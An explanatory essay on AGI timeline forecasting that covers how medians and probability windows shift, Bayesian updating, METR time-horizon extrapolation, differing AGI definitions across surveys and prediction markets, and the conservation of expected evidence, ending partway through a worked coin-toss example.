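# Shortening AGI Timelines: What Recent Progress Proves When the Path Is Unknown

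## What it means to say that AGI timelines are shortening

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most human cognitive work. Forecasters call their predictions of when it will arrive "timelines", and for several years many of them have reported that timelines are shortening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that over five years forecasts moved from mid-century towards the near term in expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. The usual explanation is that AI systems have recently improved fast, so AGI must be nearer than people thought.

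Not everyone accepts that inference, and people disagree about which side has the burden of proof. In May 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander argued in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that anyone who claims AI capabilities will never reach a given level must explain why. He wrote that someone with no worked-out model of AI progress should expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an exchange with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen instead places the burden on people who have moved from broad, uncertain forecasts to confident short ones. He argues that they must have seen some strong evidence, and asks what it was. He grants that AI systems do many tasks they could not do before, but asks why this justifies predicting that they will soon succeed at truly novel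 ones.

The two writers could agree on every measurement of every AI system and still disagree, because "timelines are shortening" describes a change in forecasters' beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Those beliefs can change in more ways than the phrase suggests.

### What a forecaster believes, and how evidence changes it

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, with some probability on each year and usually some left over for the distant future and for never. Probability here means degree of belief, because AGI will arrive at most once and nobody can count how often it arrives in 2035 over repeated trials. Someone who gives a 20% probability to AGI arriving in 2035 would consider a bet on it at four to one fair.

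Forecasters seldom publish their whole probability distribution. Most give the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median can differ from the mode, the single most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, and many readers took the year in its title for a median. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 was the mode and that their medians had been somewhat later. The mean, or average date, is an even worse summary. Someone who gives 60% to 2035 and 40% to 2135 has a median of 2035 and a mean of 2075, a year in which she does not expect AGI at all. If she gives any probability to "never", she has no mean date. So when forecasters speak of the date they expect, they nearly always mean the median.

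What should change such a distribution is evidence. Before the evidence comes in, a forecaster has a prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis on everything she knows so far. An observation counts as evidence for the hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in odds:

odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

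The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose you walk past a friend's house and wonder whether she is home. She is home at this hour about one evening in four, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. Her kitchen light is on. It is on 90% of the evenings when she is home and, because she sometimes forgets to switch it off, 30% of the evenings when she is out. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, gives odds of 3 to 3, so the probability that she is home rises from 25% to 50%. If she instead left the light on day and night, the ratio would be 1, and you would learn nothing about where she is from seeing it on.

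The same arithmetic shows why Benson-Tilsen's question matters. By his account, Demski puts about 50% on a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Someone who moves from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to Demski's 50% (even odds) has updated as though she had seen evidence nine times as likely if that outcome is coming as if it is not. She may well have seen such evidence, but then she should be able to identify it and explain why it would have been so unlikely if AGI were further off.

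### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that timelines are shortening may mean any of these:

- The expected date has moved earlier. The forecaster's median used to be 2040, and now it is 2035.
- Less time remains. The calendar has advanced towards a date that may not have changed.
- AGI has become more probable within a window of fixed length, such as the next ten years.

The time left until a forecaster expects AGI can shrink while her predicted date stays the same. Suppose her median in January 2025 is January 2035, ten years away. Four years later AGI has not arrived, and her median is still January 2035. She can truthfully report that AGI is closer than it was, because only six years remain. Her probability of AGI within ten years has also risen, because the ten-year window now ends four years after her median. If she gives 5% to each of those four years, that probability has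 gone from 50% to 70%. A listener who hears her say "my timeline has shortened" will probably suppose, wrongly, that something in AI research changed her mind about the date.

In practice, a forecaster's median date for AGI can stay about the same for a while. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* lists the medians of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. His median was 2035 in November 2025 and January 2035 two months later.

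A forecaster needs some reason to keep the same median date for years, though. Each year that passes without AGI drops out of the distribution, and its probability spreads over the remaining years, which pushes the median later. How much later depends on the shape of the distribution. Forecasters who gave the early years almost no probability barely have to move their median, but others have to move theirs a good deal. The table compares three people who all start in January 2025 with a median of January 2035, and so a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. By January 2029, all three have learned that AGI has not arrived, and only the first has some further reason to keep her date.

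| How the forecaster thinks | Median in January 2029 | Time left | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the median at January 2035 | January 2035 | 6 years | 70% |
| Spread her belief evenly over the twenty years to January 2045 | January 2037 | 8 years | 62.5% |
| Gives every year the same chance, about 6.7%, if AGI has not come before | January 2039 | 10 years | 50% |

In the middle row, the expected date has moved two years later, but less time remains until it and the probability of AGI within ten years is higher. The forecaster could correctly tell a journalist either that her timeline has lengthened or that it has shortened. In the last row, AGI is always ten years away.

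New evidence can also raise the probability of AGI within a given window without changing the median. A person with a median of 2045 might decide that a fast route to AGI is more likely than she had thought, and move fifteen percentage points of probability from the years just before 2045 into the coming decade. Her probability of AGI within ten years would rise from 10% to 25%. That increase matters a great deal for planning, but a reader who sees only her median would miss it.

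Most of the published revisions do concern the date. Sarma and colleagues cite two surveys, from 2022 and 2023, that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047, which shortened the expected wait from 38 years to 24. Only one of those 14 years was due to the passage of time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports a similar but smaller change in forecasts for the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His expected wait fell from nearly four years to a little over two, and only three months of that drop were due to the passage of time.

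Forecasters revise their AGI dates in both directions. Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their model. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, most forecasters who had made repeated predictions moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

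The largest recent jump came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They count this milestone as reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030, according to a remark of his that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This is a big claim about the date, but it is not a move from 2035 to 2027, because the 2035 forecast was for AGI and a superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone.

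The forecasters' main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the pace of work inside the AI company Anthropic. METR's central estimate, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the figure very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the report on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. People with the same report can give different dates because a date also depends on how much progress is still needed, and they disagree about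 that.

### The time horizon

Much of the progress that forecasters cite is measured by the time horizon, another of METR's products. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and estimates how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, as Twyman quotes METR in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, is "the duration at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time". A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the system itself may need ten minutes or a day. At a stricter success rate, such as 80%, the same system has a shorter horizon.

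The horizon has grown exponentially, doubling about every four months on METR's earlier chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a four-hour horizon becomes 32 hours in a year. To date a milestone, a forecaster estimates the horizon it requires and counts the doublings needed to get there. Going from eight hours to 2,000, about a working year, takes roughly eight doublings, or 32 months at four months each and 44 months at five and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in early 2026, which would bring the milestone in this example a year closer even though the milestone itself had not changed. Choosing the milestone's horizon is harder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they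 do not know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

It is also unclear how much of human work METR's tasks represent. They have mostly been tasks whose success a program can check, which are also the easiest for developers to train their systems on. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did badly on some of those that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that real work is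 messier than the benchmark, that systems manage much shorter stretches of it, and that the gap has been widening. If Naam is right, a longer horizon is still good evidence of progress on well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence about the rest of what AGI would have to do.

The dispute between Alexander and Benson-Tilsen involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how much recent progress should change a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The other is whether that progress, however steady, shows that there is no limit between current systems and AGI. A forecaster can reasonably move her median date ten years earlier because of recent progress and still assign a 20% probability to an obstacle that nobody has encountered yet.

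## The endpoint: measuring distance to something undefined

A rate of progress gives an arrival date only to someone who knows how far there is to go. A driver who averages 80 kilometres an hour will reach a town 240 kilometres away in three hours, but she cannot estimate her arrival time if she has not chosen a destination. AGI forecasters have several measures of how fast AI systems are improving, but how much more improvement AGI needs depends on what they would accept as AGI. That condition, stated exactly, is the endpoint of the forecast.

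Some well-known forecasts have no clear endpoint. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that in January 2025 the leaders of AI companies gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026. It lists "Unclear definition" among the weaknesses of their forecasts. When 2026 ends, people will not be able to agree on whether what those leaders predicted has happened.

Researchers given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about whether it already exists or is years away. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI for all of them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected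 it within two years. The poll is small, but it shows how much room for interpretation a phrase like "a wide range" leaves.

### Four definitions and what would satisfy them

Forecasters who want their predictions scored have to define AGI more specifically. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two AGI questions. It first posted the easier one under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and it now calls the same target "weakly general AI". To meet the definition, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the level of the silver Loebner Prize. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn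 the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. A system could meet all these criteria without being able to do a job such as accounting.

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder Metaculus question on the prediction market Manifold, gives the conditions in full. The Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and uses judges who are trying to identify the machine. Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must average 90% on a broad test of knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Since one system has to meet every condition, the date depends on the hardest or most neglected one. An AI that could do every office job would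 not count until it could also build the model car. However, Metaculus will accept a confident and credible statement from the developer in place of a demonstration, so a press release could be enough to resolve the question.

Even these conditions are not quite fixed. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored a copy of the question that requires the 90% average but no minimum score for each subject. That makes the test easier, since a system can now offset very low scores in a few subjects with high scores in others.

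*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that excels in all but one of these occupations does not qualify. A footnote to the same article describes the endpoint differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks may be a lower one than 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

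The institute also asked only indirectly when such a system will exist, by asking whether more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that one exists, and in what year. A forecaster then has to predict both AI progress and how generously her fellow panelists will judge it. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded an earlier result after critics pointed out the difference between forecasting what panelists will say and giving a plain probability.

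The AI Futures Project's automated coder is narrower than any of these. It depends on whether a company would rather give up its software engineers or its AI, and no company will have to choose, so outsiders would have to infer the answer. A reader of the project's blog objected that companies may come to rely on AI gradually, and that it was unclear what degree of reliance the forecasters mean. He added that layoffs are a poor measure because labour laws affect them, and suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI reaches some fraction of its payroll. He had a similar complaint about the group's definition of AGI, AIs at least as good as top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". Until someone says how many tasks "virtually all" leaves out, two people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

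| Endpoint | What would count as arrival | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests of conversation, language, maths and game play | September 2027 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coders | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026) |
| "General AI" (Metaculus) | One system passes harder tests, including building a model car | November 2030 |
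| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of a panel agree that an affordable AI beats strong professionals in every desk occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Metaculus medians come from the second half of 2026. The institute's dates come from April and May 2026 and are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held the experts' median numbers would therefore give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. Her unconditional median would be about 2057, some seven years later than the published one.

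### The same event in two wordings

The medians in the table are more than twenty years apart, but they come from different groups of people, and Metaculus users may simply expect faster progress than the institute's experts. Isolating the effect of the definition requires putting different definitions to comparable people, as the research group AI Impacts has done. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and, according to its *FAQ*, again in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

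The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was the largest, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions. They asked 1,714 people about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116.

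These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, or very soon after it. Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay, but the researchers answered both questions under the instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

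Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This probably made a difference, since someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

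The gap has persisted in every edition. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest one, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and about 10% of those invited replied. They answered in December 2024, so their opinions were almost two years old when the results were published.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
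|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The form of the question also changed the forecast, even when the definition stayed the same. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by specified years, and the other half estimated the years by which that probability would reach specified levels. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years, and the second group's a wait of 17. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year fall in the all-tasks median between 2022 and 2023, which forecasters cite as a major shift in expert opinion.

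Framing doesn't explain that fall, because AI Impacts used very similar questions in both years, which should have affected the answers about equally. But framing effects do mean that a change of definition can easily be mistaken for a change of mind. A researcher who switches from thinking about occupations to thinking about tasks might predict a date half a century earlier without having learned anything about AI.

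That happens in practice, though usually on a smaller scale. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that people often use different definitions at different times. To chart such forecasts together, the forecasting company FutureSearch used the common definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The author admits that this is a bit of a stretch for some of the researchers he included.

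Forecasts that use the same name for an endpoint may define it differently. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, "human-level machine intelligence" means AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast was 2030. The AI Impacts surveys use the same initials, HLMI, for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. Some of the twelve-year gap between the two forecasts, 2030 and 2042, must come from physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery, which the first definition leaves out, and some from differences in who chose to answer.

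### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose a forecaster tries to avoid all this by choosing a number. She decides that AGI will have arrived when AI systems reach some 50% time horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(horizon required / horizon now)

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours". A month of human work is about 167 hours, 10.4 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon from 16 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace, or about 24 months if it doubles every seven, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025.

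| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

A vague endpoint changes the forecast date less than one might expect. A three-year task is 36 times as long as a one-month task, but at the faster pace it arrives only 20 months later, because under exponential growth each doubling adds about as much to the horizon as all the earlier ones combined. Misjudging the required horizon by a factor of ten shifts the date by 13 months. So if AGI corresponds to some horizon, and if the doublings continue, a forecaster does not need to know that horizon very precisely. The doubling time matters more. Changing it from four months to seven delays the one-year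 task by 21 months.

The table's starting point is less certain than it looks. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the calculation begins at the edge of what METR could measure. The calculation also uses a 50% success rate, when even 80% would be too low for most jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the same model's horizon at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Requiring 80% success therefore moves the starting point back by at least 2.4 doublings, which adds more than nine months to every date in the faster column and about 17 months to every date in the slower one.

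The bigger problem is that AGI may not correspond to any horizon. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a system that can finish a year-long programming project might still fail at an hour of negotiating, teaching or editing. Arguably, though, a system that can finish a year's work on anything must be able to plan, notice its mistakes and learn from what goes wrong, and those abilities are useful almost everywhere. A very long horizon would then be a sign of general ability, even though METR measured it mainly in software. This is a reasonable guess about how abilities go together, but the growth of the horizon does not test it.

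The Forecasting Research Institute's experts evidently do not equate AGI with the ability to complete long tasks. They gave even odds that an AI system would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050. If AI reached the first milestone well ahead of schedule, they would not have to shift their AGI date by the same amount, because they expect most of the progress needed for AGI to come after that milestone.

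In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measure progress differently, by how often models succeed at tasks of a given length. They had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI systems to complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. That would be a remarkable change in office work, but their standard is "minimally sufficient quality", while the institute's definition of AGI requires better work than nine in ten professionals produce. Even if their projection is right, it doesn't show when AI will meet that higher standard.

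### When an AI system passes the test

ARC-AGI-3, a test of general ability from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, has already gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved for AI systems. It consists of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system must work out for itself what to do. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

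*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that by September the model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it sees and remembers. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

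Some people will see this as moving the goalposts. A test with AGI in its name comes out, AI systems fail it, and commentators take the failure as proof that something essential is missing. Six months later a system passes, and commentators decide the test didn't measure AGI. If this can happen with every test, then no result could count against the claim that AGI is still far away. The complaint has some support, since Metaculus used to call the target of its easier question AGI and now calls it weakly general AI.

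The other reading is that ARC-AGI-3 was never an endpoint. Its designers picked tasks that people find easy and AI systems found hard. A general intelligence ought to manage them, but many systems that are not general might too. People also have good reason to revise their idea of what is missing. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares AI to computer graphics, where each year's demonstration looked wonderful until the next year's added something, such as realistic hair, that nobody had noticed was missing. On this view, we learn what general intelligence requires partly by building systems that lack it.

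Which reading is right depends on what a person committed to beforehand. None of the four definitions in the first table mentions ARC-AGI-3, so anyone who was using one of them can consistently say that AGI has not arrived. Metaculus also deliberately gave its original question a modest target, noting in the question's text that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a companion question about matching human intelligence. The charge is fair against anyone who treated the score of 0.50% as evidence that AGI was far away and then treated 62.7% as irrelevant, because by the same reasoning the higher score must be evidence of some progress.

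The scores don't measure how much progress AI has made, because the test's designers chose what counts as 100% and the test can't register any improvement beyond that. Someone who plotted the scores from March to September could have predicted quite well when AI would solve ARC-AGI-3, but would have learned little about when it could run a company or a laboratory.

### Forecasting towards a vague endpoint

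This difficulty predates these measurements. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, asked how anyone would know that AI was on its way to transforming the world. He was forecasting systems that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Population forecasters can extend a line on a chart to the year when the world will have ten billion people. Karnofsky saw no such line for "transformativeness", and thought experts would fiercely dispute any way of drawing one.

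AI does not develop in the order that people do. Computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell cats from dogs. Karnofsky wrote that it would be convenient if AI systems instead passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on at regular intervals up to Nobel-winning research. He also considered that AI might first do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on, which is close to what METR later began to measure. He expected even that progression to be confusing to extrapolate, much as someone who had never seen a child grow up could not tell from watching an eight-year-old how far she was from making a scientific discovery.

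He still forecast a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He argued that people can sometimes foresee an unfamiliar event from an underlying trend. Water at 150° Fahrenheit shows no sign of bubbling, but if it was at 70° a while ago and is still heating up, it will soon boil. Early in 2020, hospitals were not full, but people who paid attention to the growth in infections had enough warning.

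The analogy works because we know water boils at 212°. For AI, forecasters can read the thermometer reasonably well but have to guess the boiling point. Karnofsky wanted to find quantities that change regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, and then argue that AGI-like systems become likely once those quantities pass some level. But choosing that level brings back all the uncertainty about the endpoint. In a later post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of one such method and defended it as a way to set rough bounds on the date.

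Rough bounds on when AGI will arrive are easier to defend if several definitions of it lead to similar forecasts. Sarma and colleagues make a version of this argument. They acknowledge that the expected date varies enormously with the definition, but find that forecasts have moved earlier under all the main ones. They conclude that the shift toward earlier dates is robust even though the dates themselves are not.

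This is right about recent years. Between 2022 and 2024, the AI Impacts median moved 18 years earlier for all tasks and 66 years earlier for all occupations. The forecast for the harder Metaculus question moved from September 2032, in Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy, to November 2030 later that year. The definitions agree less over a longer period. From 2016 to 2022, when AI advanced rapidly, the all-tasks median moved one year earlier and the all-occupations median moved 28 years later.

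Forecasts for concrete tasks also moved much less than those for AGI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers in both 2022 and 2023 about 32 specific achievements, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates moved one year earlier, and for 11 of the 32 they moved later. Many of these achievements were already expected within a few years, so their dates had less room to shift. Still, researchers moved their forecasts for the vaguest milestones decades earlier in the same year that they barely changed their forecasts for concrete tasks, which is a reason to be careful about how much of the larger shift came from evidence.

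Forecasts under the different definitions support the claim that AGI is probably nearer than researchers thought in 2022, but their medians range from 2027 to 2098.

A forecaster who is unsure of the endpoint can include that uncertainty in her forecast. Suppose she puts 40% on a one-month horizon being enough for AGI, 30% on one year and 20% on three years. She puts the last 10% on no horizon being enough, because AGI needs something METR's tasks do not measure. If the horizon doubles every seven months, her median is 49 months away. If she then learns that it doubles every four months, her median reasonably falls to 28 months. But the 10% does not change, because a faster doubling time is no evidence about whether the horizon measures the right thing.

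## When new progress is a reason to change a forecast

New progress should change a forecast of when AGI will arrive only to the extent that competing hypotheses predicted that progress differently. If people who think AGI is far away also expected a new model to be as good as it is, the model is no reason to expect AGI sooner, however impressive its users find it.

### Fast, expected and slow progress

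Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster considers three hypotheses: AGI arrives before 2032 ("near"), from 2032 through 2041 ("middle"), or after 2041, if at all ("far"). For each hypothesis, she estimates how likely AI progress over the coming year is to be faster than the recent trend, on trend, or slower if that hypothesis is true. The numbers are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Faster than trend | On trend | Slower than trend |
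|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 20% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Far | 40% | 20% | 50% | 30% |

At the end of the year, she multiplies each prior by the figure in the column for what happened. After a fast year, that gives 10% for near (20% × 50%), 12% for middle and 8% for far. These add up to 30%, the chance she had given to a fast year. Near accounts for 10 of those 30 points, so its probability rises from 20% to a third. The next table shows the same calculation for the other two outcomes, with rounded figures. The median dates assume that she spreads her "middle" probability evenly over its ten years. Before the year began, her median was mid-2039.

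| What she sees | Chance of seeing it | Near | Middle | Far | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than trend | 30% | 33% | 40% | 27% | Early 2036 |
| On trend | 48% | 17% | 42% | 42% | January 2040 |
| Slower than trend | 22% | 9% | 36% | 55% | After 2041 |

The most likely outcome is progress on trend, which moves her median half a year later, even if that progress is as large as another eightfold rise in the time horizon. Her median moves later because she thought a fast year was more likely if AGI were near, and the year wasn't fast. If she had given an on-trend year the same 50% chance under all three hypotheses, seeing one would not have changed her forecast.

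Forecasters sometimes move their AGI dates later even after a year of good progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that progress in 2025 was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The author had seen reasonable arguments that the year would be very fast, and so concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely.

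### Why the average has to stay the same

Before the year begins, the forecaster can work out what she will believe on average when it ends. Her probability for "near" will be 33.3% with a chance of 30%, 16.7% with a chance of 48%, and 9.1% with a chance of 22%. The weighted average is 10% + 8% + 2% = 20%, which is where she started. This will be so whatever numbers she puts in the first table. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E:

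P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The first line is true because E either happens or doesn't. The second rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. Its right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, called this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in a post of that title. Statisticians use it too, and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it.

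Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches try to seem virtuous. The two can't both be evidence of witchcraft, because if one raises the probability, the other must lower it.

A sceptic may treat each failure of an AI system as a sign that AGI is far away, and each success as a sign that the task was easier than it looked. A success can show that, but if no success would ever make her forecast an earlier date, then no failure can be a reason to forecast a later one. An enthusiast makes the same mistake if he concludes from an impressive new model that AGI is close, and from a disappointing one that the companies must be hiding something better.

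The rule averages over everything the forecaster now considers possible, so her forecast can still move steadily towards the truth. If AGI is near, fast years are more common than she expects, and after one year her probability for "near" will average about 24%, compared with about 19% if AGI isn't near. If AGI arrives in 2031, people looking back will therefore probably find that good forecasters had been moving towards that date for years.

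The rule also assumes she can tell which kind of year she has had. Suppose excited press coverage leads her to mistake half of all on-trend years for fast ones. She will then classify 54% of years as fast and 24% as on-trend. If she keeps using the second table, her average probability for "near" will rise from 20% to 24%, though nothing about AI has changed. She would be better off deciding in advance what counts as fast.

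*Updating for Externalists* describes a deeper version of this difficulty. It considers people who think it's possible to have a piece of evidence without having evidence that you have it. If they updated in the usual way, they could design experiments guaranteed to raise their confidence in a claim, whether or not it was true. The paper concludes that they should give up the usual way of updating, because running such experiments isn't rational inquiry.

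### The argument from three successes

An online commenter has argued that expected progress should normally shorten timelines. In his view, if a new AI model is better than the last one and your timeline doesn't get shorter, then your old timeline or your new one was probably wrong. He compares AI development to tossing a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The chance of three heads in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the first toss lands heads, as expected, the chance rises to 64% because only two more are needed.

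If AGI requires three successes, each with an 80% chance, then each success raises the probability of AGI. The average of the possible later forecasts still equals the current forecast, because a single failure would reduce that probability to zero.

| Successes so far | Chance of all three | Change if the next succeeds (80%) | Change if the next fails (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | +12.8 points | −51.2 points |
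| One | 64% | +16 points | −64 points |
| Two | 80% | +20 points | −80 points |

In each row, the fall is four times the size of the rise and a quarter as likely. A forecaster in this position should expect her probability to go up after the next toss, but she can't raise it ahead of time, because the possibility of the larger fall offsets the likely rise.

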